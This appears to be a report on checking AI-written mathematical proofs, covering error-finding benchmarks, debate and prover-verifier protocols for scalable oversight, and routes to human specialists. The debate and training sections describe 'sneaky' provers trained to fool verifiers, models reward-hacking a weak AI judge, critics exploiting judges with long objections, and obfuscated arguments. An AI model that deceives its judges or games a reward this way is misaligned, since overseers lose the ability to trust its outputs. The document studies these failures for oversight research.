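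GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, found every known issue in only 46% of the research papers. It led the best open model by 26 points, compared with about 10 points on Naik and colleagues' competition problems. Using a stronger model seems to help more with research papers than with olympiad solutions.

### Technical papers outside mathematics

AI checkers did very badly on the first test of this kind for science more broadly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced the SPOT benchmark in 2025, with 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to an erratum or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 of its reports matched no known error for every one that did.

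Over eight runs, models rarely found the same error twice. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* also reports that a model's stated confidence was only weakly related to whether it found the real error. In specialists' case studies, even the strongest models made mistakes that resembled a student's misconceptions.

All of those models are now well out of date. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 and used it to look for mistakes in published AI papers. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, which argues for such audits, reports that people examined a sample of 316 candidate findings and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

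SPOT's 6% precision and the later sample's 83% are not directly comparable because they use different scoring rules. SPOT counted a report as false unless it matched a recorded error, while in the later sample people judged whether each report was right. A checker that reported only ten real but unrecorded errors would score zero under the first rule and 100% under the second. Better models surely account for part of the difference, but nobody can say how much without applying one rule to both.

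A precision of 83% also doesn't measure recall. In a survey of reviewers and conference chairs, also in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. The respondents thought that the AI read thoroughly and was good at finding technical errors, but that it overstated minor issues, misread details and lacked judgement about the big picture. Many errors that only specialists can see are technical, which favours the AI, but a misread detail can produce a false alarm that only a specialist can dismiss.

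### Do the prover and the checker share blind spots?

If an AI system treats a false lemma as true, it may use the lemma in a proof and then approve the proof for the same reason. A second system trained on the same papers may approve it too. Measuring this directly would require collecting flawed proofs from several families of models and having every family check all of them. None of the tests above did that, so the evidence is indirect.

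Some of the evidence is worrying. Naik and colleagues saw checkers repeat a proof's bad reasoning and endorse it. Barkallah and colleagues cite earlier work on systems in which one model repeatedly writes proofs and another grades them. The grader sometimes missed the same basic mistake across a series of attempts. The researchers got around this by extracting the doubtful lemma and having it checked separately from the argument that made it look plausible.

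MathErrataBench also suggests that AI models tend to miss the same issues. If its eleven models had missed issues independently, fewer than one of the 717 issues would be expected to be missed by all eleven, but 72 were. This is partly because some issues are hard for everybody, and 57 of the 72 were minor. Still, an editor can't treat eleven clean reports as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

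Other results suggest that having the same company make both the writing and checking models matters less than one might fear. OpenAI's internal model wrote the eleven preprints, and OSVerify found mistakes in all of them using another OpenAI model. In the Manin case, reviews by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models missed the error, but an older OpenAI model found it when run inside OSVerify.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, three models each wrote proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, did so three times. The researchers compared proofs by dividing the number of citations that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. The average was about 0.68 between AI runs but only 0.37 between AI and human proofs, so AI systems do tend to argue alike, but their errors were less alike. Claude Opus 4.6 made 26 errors over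 its three runs, but it got only four propositions wrong twice and none wrong all three times. The two newer models made no errors that the AI judge could find.

Euclid's work is far from specialist mathematics, and every model has been trained on a great deal of writing about it. A narrow field may have only a handful of relevant papers, and one of them may be wrong or omit a condition that its authors considered obvious. Models from different companies will mostly have been trained on those same papers, so using a different model to check the proof is unlikely to help much with such an error. A checker that has to prove each cited result, or at least confirm that its hypotheses hold, has a better chance of finding it.

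## Can a non-specialist judge a dispute between AI systems about a proof?

If one AI system reports an error in a proof, another can usually write a defence of the proof. An editor who doesn't know the field then has two confident arguments and no obvious way to choose between them. This is a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work they can't fully check on their own. Researchers have looked for rules that make such disputes easier to judge.

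### From 1,024 steps to one

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. Each system gains only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and his co-authors compare the game to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

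In a debate, one system defends the proof and the other attacks it. Suppose the proof has 1,024 steps and step 700 is wrong. The defender states exactly what the proof has established after step 512. The critic must then say which half contains the error, and picks steps 513 to 1,024. The defender states what holds after step 768, and the critic picks steps 513 to 768. After ten such choices only step 700 is left, and the judge reads that step and the statements it relies on.

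If the proof is correct, the critic ends up pointing at a valid step and loses. A proof of about a million steps would need only twenty rounds.

A non-specialist can judge such a dispute if the critic can find the error and the judge can recognise it without knowing the field. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play could settle a large class of problems, including some that would take the judge an astronomically long time to solve alone. But their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the error.

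### When the last step is a citation

Judging is easy if step 700 divides by zero. It is harder if the step reads "by Lemma 2.3 of Smith, x = y", as in the imaginary paper about a twelve-hour clock.

Debate would still work well in that case. The critic would quote the claim on the first page of Smith's paper that every clock has a prime number of hours, and the judge could see that twelve is not prime. An outsider working alone might never have opened that page.

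ChatGPT's error in First Proof's Problem 5 is harder to judge. The critic could show the judge that the cited result holds for almost every starting shape, while the proof needs it to hold for all of them. The defender could reply that a standard argument extends the result to the remaining shapes. Such replies are sometimes true, so the judge has to know the subject or ask to see the argument.

In Problem 8, ProofCouncil cited two papers for a fact about matroids that neither paper proves. A judge could confirm this by reading them, but would still have to decide whether the missing proof is routine. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper about the system, reports that the system's own AI critic accepted the solution. The researchers later gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After it was given the human proof, it identified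 how much was missing and changed its verdict to major revisions. So a critic can roughly locate a problem and still misjudge how serious it is.

The judge could make the defender prove the cited fact, and the halving would start again inside that proof. The main obstacle is that a person has to understand the words in the final step. Length matters less, since doubling it adds only one round. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, argue that experts are often right to be 90% confident in things they couldn't justify to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert's concepts make the argument short, but the expert may trust those concepts because of experience that no short argument conveys.

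Debate is unnecessary when an AI system can write the whole proof in Lean, so it is more useful for proofs that nobody has formalised.

The dispute over Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture got as far as a single step, Corollary 3.12, and outsiders still can't judge it.

### When nobody can find the error

Barnes and Christiano also found that a critic can know an argument is wrong without being able to show where. In 2020 they reported on debates, mostly about physics questions, with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

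Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers, and it also works with 8,633, which is 89 × 97. There is a quick way to show that this number is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 7,020. Now suppose a dishonest defender says that 8,633 is prime because

1. no whole number from 2 to 46 divides it, and
2. no whole number from 47 to 92 divides it.

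If a number this size has a factor other than 1 and itself, it has one below 93. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but has to find the factor 89 to know which, and that takes about a minute. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, nobody has published a way to find a factor in a reasonable time, so the critic can only guess at each halving.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, because a list of ranges looks nothing like an honest proof. But in their physics debates, they could not find a feature that distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too, and some had about 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

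Spot checks don't help much. If one step in 1,024 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has about a 10% chance of hitting it. The judge also can't just take a critic's word that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say this about any long proof.

Carlos Simpson refuted a theorem of Voevodsky and Kapranov with a counterexample, without being able to say which step of their proof was wrong. A debate could let the critic do the same. A counterexample would settle the dispute if the judge could check it, but the critic can find one only if the theorem itself is false.

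### Two protocols with guarantees

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gets around obfuscation by making the defender write out the whole argument in enough detail that a very patient person could check it all. The critic then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. A defender who claimed that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write down every division, which is impossible. For the claim that 8,633 is prime, the list has 91 divisions, and the critic can check them until it finds that 89 divides 8,633 exactly.

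They prove that the honest side always wins this game, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict the judge's answers and that those answers define what is correct.

A second theorem covers judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate improves the odds. The number of judgements needed depends on K, which measures how far small changes in the judge's answers can shift the final result. K is small if the conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence. In a proof, where one bad step can invalidate the whole argument, K can be as large as the number of steps, and then the theorem saves no human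 effort. The constants in the published protocol are also so large that the judge would have to answer millions of times even if K were 1.

Neither theorem covers a judge who is reliably wrong about some kind of question, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. An outsider who accepts a citation because its wording looks right is that kind of judge. The same gap affects *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which defines a measure of the fewest places a judge must check for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. The measure doesn't include the preparation needed for each check, which may take months for a step about matroids.

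A written argument that a person can judge may also be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes back to splitting arguments into parts, but changes the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, only gives a probability that each part is true, rather than having to find the error. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and scores only if it is right. The debate continues inside that part, and a person judges the last part.

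In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two ranges a 50% chance of containing no factor. One estimate is too low and the other too high, but the prover can't find the factor either, so it doesn't know which is which and can't expect to gain.

The main theorem makes two promises:

- **An honest prover can win.** If the prover can correctly answer every question its argument raises, and the argument is stable, the prover's expected score is at least a certain minimum, whatever the estimator does.
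- **A dishonest prover can't do well on average.** For any prover there is an estimator, using a limited amount of extra computation, that holds the prover's average score to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin.

To get a high score, a prover should therefore give correct answers. The second promise doesn't require stability, so a bad argument loses even if it is obfuscated. But a correct argument that isn't stable may lose too.

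The number ρ measures an argument's stability. If each part of the argument has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion should have at most a ρ% chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Reversing that majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

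A mathematical proof is as unstable as this definition allows. If a proof has 1,024 steps and exactly one is wrong, each step has about a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, yet the proof is certain to fail. Splitting the proof in half ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each split, and the theorem's minimum score shrinks to 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. The margin has to be smaller than that to be meaningful, and the bound on the estimator's computation grows with the square of one over the margin, which is more than four million. Checking all 1,024 steps would take far less computation. The protocol seems better suited to weighing a body of evidence than to checking a proof.

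The paper is also an example of the problem it studies. Its first preprint had an error in the main theorem, because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed overall ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are among its current authors, found and fixed the mistake.

### Training AI to write proofs that are easier to check

Developers could also train AI systems to write arguments that a weaker reader can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small one, the verifier, judged them. The verifier's training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

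The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it, and repeated the cycle.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution contains the error 9 × 5 = 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three, and a reader who checks only the multiplication will miss that. A reader can miss a wrong definition at the start of a research proof in the same way.

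OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. But when the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became so hard to follow that people made nearly twice as many errors.

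The more readable prover was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. It got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of this loss by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. In their tests, on small and now very old models, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

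Rewriting a proof could hide the original error. Kim and Lee count a rewrite as faithful if it reaches the same final answer, but a rewritten proof could reach the same theorem by a different argument, as can happen with formalisation. Both methods also need problems with known answers for training, and nobody has a large supply of research proofs whose subtle errors are all known.

### What happened when people and weaker models judged

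Most experiments before 2025 used questions about a story or article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate often helped the judge because debaters could quote the relevant passages. It helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that judges did worse with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, than with debate.

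A reader from outside the field is between these two cases. They have the proof in front of them but haven't read most of the papers it cites, so a critic who quotes the right sentence from one of those papers could help a lot.

More recent work shows that a critic helps only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones on programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In those pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. Five pairings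 are too few to establish a rule, but an editor who forwards an AI objection without checking it is acting like the judges that did not benefit.

In that study, one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Stopping after one critique would make the method much less work to run.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate during training. They trained a model on competition-style maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the known answers brought accuracy to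 77.3%.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it won on almost every problem. A 150-word limit stopped this, but the researchers note that it also kept the critic from explaining some points properly. That could be a serious restriction in a dispute about a research proof, where stating the hypotheses of one cited theorem can take 150 words. The judge also decided only whether the final answer was right, so a bad argument for a correct answer counted as a success.

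*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the debate condition, judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser instead of a debate, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

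The improvement is encouraging, but with roughly a hundred people in each experiment, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3% when the researchers weighted their votes. An editor could similarly ask several mathematicians from neighbouring fields, though they may all lack the same piece of knowledge.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a repeated first impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Jargon alone moved them by about 7 points, but too few people saw those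 debates to rule out chance. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, but training a system to win debates would also select for such tricks. In research mathematics, an outsider can't easily tell needless jargon from necessary terms.

None of these experiments used research mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides datasets for such tests, containing wrong answers with the errors marked by experts, but AI models had already matched or passed its conservative estimates of expert performance on most of these datasets. It also found that people can disagree about where an error is even when they have both the correct answer and the flawed one.

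The closest evidence from research mathematics comes from ProofCouncil's run in First Proof's second batch, where an AI critic reviewed drafts before specialists saw the result. On Problem 10, a critic with memory of the earlier drafts accepted versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while a critic without that memory rejected every draft. On Problem 3, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, but the referees later passed it with minor revisions. An outsider who trusted the critic would have rejected a correct proof.

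## How can a proof reach the few people able to check it?

An outsider who can't settle a dispute between two AI systems has to ask a specialist. Someone must first work out which specialist can check the proof, then persuade that person to spend time on it.

### How editors and software choose reviewers

Mathematics journals mostly rely on their editors' own knowledge to find referees. An editor who works near the subject can often name a few suitable people from memory. Other editors ask colleagues, look at who wrote the papers in the bibliography, or search online. Craven described the risk that an online search will turn up people whose papers were written by an AI system.

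Many journals also let authors suggest reviewers. An author in a small field may be the best judge of who could check the proof, but has a reason to name friends. Publishers have retracted papers after discovering that authors had invented reviewers and written the reports themselves. Someone who got a proof from an AI system may not know who to suggest.

Large computer science conferences receive thousands of papers at once, so they use software. For each reviewer r and paper p, the software calculates a score s(r, p), usually by comparing the words in the paper with the words in the reviewer's own publications. It then looks for the assignment that does the following:

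- **Maximise** the sum of s(r, p) × x(r, p) over all reviewers and papers, where x(r, p) is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 if not.
- **Give each paper** the required number of reviewers.
- **Give each reviewer** no more than a set number of papers.

Here is an example with three invented reviewers and three papers, where each paper needs one reviewer and each reviewer takes one paper.

| Reviewer | Knots | Braids | Matroids |
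|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ana is the best match for all three papers but can take only one. Of the six possible assignments, the highest total score is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7, which comes from giving the braid paper to Ana, the knot paper to Ben and the matroid paper to Chloe, who knows almost nothing about matroids.

The organisers could instead maximise the lowest score. Ana would get the paper on matroids, Ben the one on knots and Chloe the one on braids. The total would drop to 1.5, but no paper would score below 0.3. This seems a better aim for AI-written proofs, since an error that only a specialist can see is most likely to go unnoticed in the paper with the worst match. Even 0.3 may be too low, so the software should also be able to report that nobody on the list can check a paper.

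The scores themselves are not very reliable. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023), Stelmakh and colleagues collected 477 ratings from 58 researchers of their own expertise on papers they had read. They then used popular scoring methods to predict which of two papers a researcher was better qualified to review. The methods got 12–30% of the easy comparisons wrong and 36–43% of the hard ones. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. Distinguishing a specialist from someone in a neighbouring field is probably one of the harder comparisons.

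Matching words also favours people who know the problem, and the proof may use tools from a different subject.

### Sending one step instead of the whole paper

A specialist who would decline to review a 60-page paper might still answer one question about it. For First Proof's Problem 5, that question could have been whether the result ChatGPT cited holds for every starting shape or only for almost every one. Someone who knew the result could have answered in minutes.

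An AI system could find such questions by rewriting the proof as modules, as Barkallah and colleagues do, and setting aside any that Lean has checked. For each remaining step that looks doubtful, an editor would send a specialist the exact premises, the conclusion and the statement of any cited theorem. Different steps could go to different people. Each specialist could answer that the step is right, that it is wrong, or that the question leaves out something they need.

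Splitting up a proof can hide errors. If the rewritten module adds a condition, the specialist may approve a step that isn't in the original proof. Several specialists could also each approve their own step while missing a wrong definition that all the steps share. Someone who sees only one step can't notice that the proof's methods are too weak to prove its theorem, so at least one person should still read an outline of the whole argument.

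Someone also has to decide which steps are worth a specialist's time. Researchers in machine learning study this as deferral, where a model handles some cases and passes the others to a person. A simple rule compares the costs. Let p be the chance that the AI checker's verdict is wrong, q the chance that the specialist's verdict is wrong, C the cost of a wrong verdict, and t the specialist's time. Asking the specialist is worthwhile if

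(p − q) × C > t.

Suppose the AI checker has a 10% chance of being wrong about a step, the specialist has a 2% chance, and a wrong verdict would waste 50 hours of other people's work. Asking the specialist saves 8% of 50 hours, or 4 hours on average, so it is worth an hour of their time. If a wrong verdict would waste only 5 hours, asking saves 24 minutes on average, which is less than the hour it takes.

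Nobody knows p for a particular step, and the SPOT tests of published papers found that an AI checker's stated confidence is a poor guide to it. A checker that believes a false lemma will be confident about it, so a rule based only on confidence would keep the worst errors away from specialists. However confident the checker is, it seems safer to send specialists some kinds of step, such as a definition the AI system wrote itself or a citation whose hypotheses nobody has confirmed.

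### Four routes to a specialist

Recent results have reached specialists in several ways.

| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Private invitations | The unit distance disproof, May 2026 | Apparently at least 11 days |
| Expert panel | Anthropic's lattice results, November 2026 | 14 days |
| Open posting | Chen's quantum algorithm, April 2024 | 8 days until someone found the flaw |
| Public forum | Erdős Problems, ProofForum | No fixed time |

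The three results with a definite time were all important enough to give specialists a reason to drop other work, so these times are a poor guide to how long an ordinary paper would wait.

### Nine mathematicians and the unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points can have 8 such pairs if arranged in a row and 12 if arranged in a square grid. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n¹⁺ᵋ for any fixed ε above zero.

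An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by finding arrangements of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵋ pairs at distance 1, for a fixed ε > 0. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof. Its ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The unit distance problem is about geometry, but the proof uses algebraic number theory. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check it because he knew about infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of ever larger number systems. Litt had little experience with the problem, but he soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Two of the other mathematicians, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never come across the problem.

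Software that matched the words of the problem to reviewers' papers might well have missed all three. OpenAI's staff understood the proof well enough to see what kind of expert it needed, but someone who submits an AI-written proof without understanding it can't tell.

The paper has nine authors, but that does not mean nine people checked the proof independently. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Will Sawin realised that one prime number could do what the model had used many to do, and the group published a complete proof that is simpler and somewhat more general than the model's. This is better evidence of checking than the number of authors, because it is hard to simplify a proof in this way without understanding it.

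Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages. He writes that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. One source in the paper's bibliography has an access date of 9 May, and the paper came out on 20 May, which suggests the process took at least 11 days.

### A panel for lattice cryptography

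A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, so the US standards agency NIST has based new encryption standards on them. These include ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures, and ML-KEM, which now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

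On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared new results about lattices with several cryptographers. The most prominent was a quantum attack on problems of the type that both standards rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers.

This panel did not have to referee the proofs line by line, because Lean had checked them against their formal statements. The panel concentrated on what the results mean for the encryption people use, which Lean can't assess.

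An invented example shows why that takes an expert. Suppose the best known attack on a system of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and someone proves that a new attack takes n to the power 16 × log₂ n. The new attack is much faster for large systems. If n is 65,536, it takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. But if n is 256, it is far slower, taking 2¹⁰²⁴ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. Someone who reads only the theorem might conclude that a system of size 256 is broken, although nobody would use the new attack on it.

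Anthropic's attack gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding more components of that size. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions. It expects improvements to the attack, but can't yet tell whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards in practice.

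The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also urged organisations to use the highest security level they can support and to design systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly. This advice depends on how the standards work, what they replace, and what would happen if people delayed, so no theorem implies it.

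Martin reports that only AI models had compared the formal Lean statements with the papers, and that no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs. If a Lean statement didn't match its paper, the panel could have been assessing a theorem that nobody had proved. The panel also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. The margin is so large that a modest mistake in the estimate would hardly matter, but an overlooked, more efficient version of the attack might matter.

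### Open posting and Chen's algorithm

A bigger threat to lattice cryptography seemed to appear in April 2024, when Chen (2024) claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that a quantum computer could quickly solve certain versions of learning with errors (LWE). This problem is like the simultaneous equations taught in school, except that each answer is slightly wrong. A computer can easily solve hundreds of equations when the answers are exact, but nobody knows a fast method when they contain small random errors, and much of lattice cryptography depends on no such method existing.

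Yilei Chen posted the paper publicly on 10 April. That same day, D P (2024) asked a post-quantum cryptography mailing list whether the algorithm was valid, in a thread called *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. The first people to reply instead compared its conditions with the numbers used in Kyber and Dilithium (now called ML-KEM and ML-DSA). Divesh Aggarwal, a specialist at the National University of Singapore, told them that "the most important thing is to check for correctness."

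Few people could check all of Chen's paper. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm* (2024) that he was not an expert in lattices or quantum computing, and that the experts were busy with the paper. Nigel Smart was not an expert in quantum computing either, so in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (2024) he left the quantum part aside and studied the algorithm's parameters. On 16 April he reported that he could not satisfy one of the algorithm's conditions. By the next day he had more or less resolved the problem by writing to Chen.

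On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in Step 9 of Chen's paper, and his main claim no longer held. Bruce Schneier's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) quotes the note Chen added to the paper, in which he thanks them both and says he doesn't know how to fix the bug.

Readers did the step-level routing themselves. They chose the parts they understood, said which parts they had skipped, and put their questions to an author who could answer them. The process took only eight days, but the result threatened a large part of the internet's future security, and the mailing list thread alone has had about 7,000 views. Most AI-written proofs won't attract that much attention.

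Less famous claims may depend on one person choosing to check them. In October, Apon (2025) published a note on a paper by Zhang about quantum algorithms for lattices. The first version of the algorithm needed the answer before it could compute it.

Posting a paper openly is also risky if it describes an attack that works on systems already in use, because criminals can read it too. In July 2026, Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering. Anthropic asked outside academics to validate the result and told HAWK's developers before publishing anything, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

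### Public forums

A forum gives specialists one place to look for proofs in their field. The best known is the Erdős Problems site, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions already in print. Bloom, who knows the literature, publicly corrected the claim (Korbonits, 2026, *The Verification Problem*). Seven months later he was one of the nine mathematicians on the unit distance paper.

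Specialists can respond quickly on such a site if a proof is short. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem about sets of whole numbers that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and the model solved it in less than a page. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, soon praised the proof's elegance, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). But the site also has proofs that no expert has offered to vouch for.

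Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples has built a forum for AI-written mathematics in general. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, compares it to GitHub, where programmers share code and suggest changes. Readers can point out gaps, repair them, note that a result is already known, or certify that a proof seems correct. Researchers can also see which problems an AI system has already tried, so they don't all pay to generate the same argument.

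Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail, and says this is partly the point of the experiment. A group theorist who cares about one of the problems might read its solution, but if nobody comments, a visitor can't tell whether specialists found no errors or never looked. A forum could help by showing who has read each part of a proof and which steps they checked.

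### Thirty years of refereeing

None of these routes could handle OpenAI's October release as a whole. Suppose each of the 722 manuscripts needs two referees, and each referee needs 40 hours. That makes

722 × 2 × 40 = 57,760 hours.

This is about 30 years of work for one person working 1,920 hours a year (40 hours a week for 48 weeks). But nobody referees full-time. If each specialist gave 100 hours a year, finishing in one year would take 578 specialists in the right fields.

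The 40 hours are a guess. At the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees spend on a typical paper, the total would be about 13,000 hours, or nearly seven working years. But AI-written proofs can be unusually slow to read. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes receiving an AI-written proof, a little over seven pages long, that settled one of his own open problems. Although he works in that area, he struggled to follow the intuition or keep all the notation in his head. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and his proof took two pages.

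Lean could reduce the work considerably. On Xena, Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the manuscripts, or about 325, came with some Lean code. If one specialist spent five hours checking the formal statement in each of these, and the other 397 still got two full reviews, the total would be about 33,400 hours, or 17 working years. This estimate is optimistic because in some manuscripts the code doesn't cover the main theorem.

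AI companies could also release fewer papers. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Alex Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day. He would rather have one that writes ten a year, each with a formal proof and a formal statement he can read for himself.

### What to send first

Because specialists have little time, it makes sense for them to start with manuscripts that have no Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew had none, and all three depended on the same faulty construction, so a specialist who checked that construction first could have caught all three failures.

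A rough way to rank papers for checking is to multiply the chance of an error by the number of papers it would affect. If a lemma has a 5% chance of being wrong and 12 papers rely on it, the expected number of affected papers is 0.6. For a paper that no others rely on, with a 30% chance of an error, the number is only 0.3. The lemma should therefore be checked first, even though it is more likely to be right. The ranking should also account for how long each check would take.

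Proofs whose errors could do harm outside mathematics deserve a specialist's time first. A wrong claim about an encryption standard, for example, could lead companies to abandon a sound system or keep using a broken one. Papers that interest only a few mathematicians can wait, as long as they are clearly labeled as unchecked by a specialist.

### Paying and crediting the people who check

First Proof paid specialists to grade its June solutions, which they did in two days of meetings. A typical review takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task."

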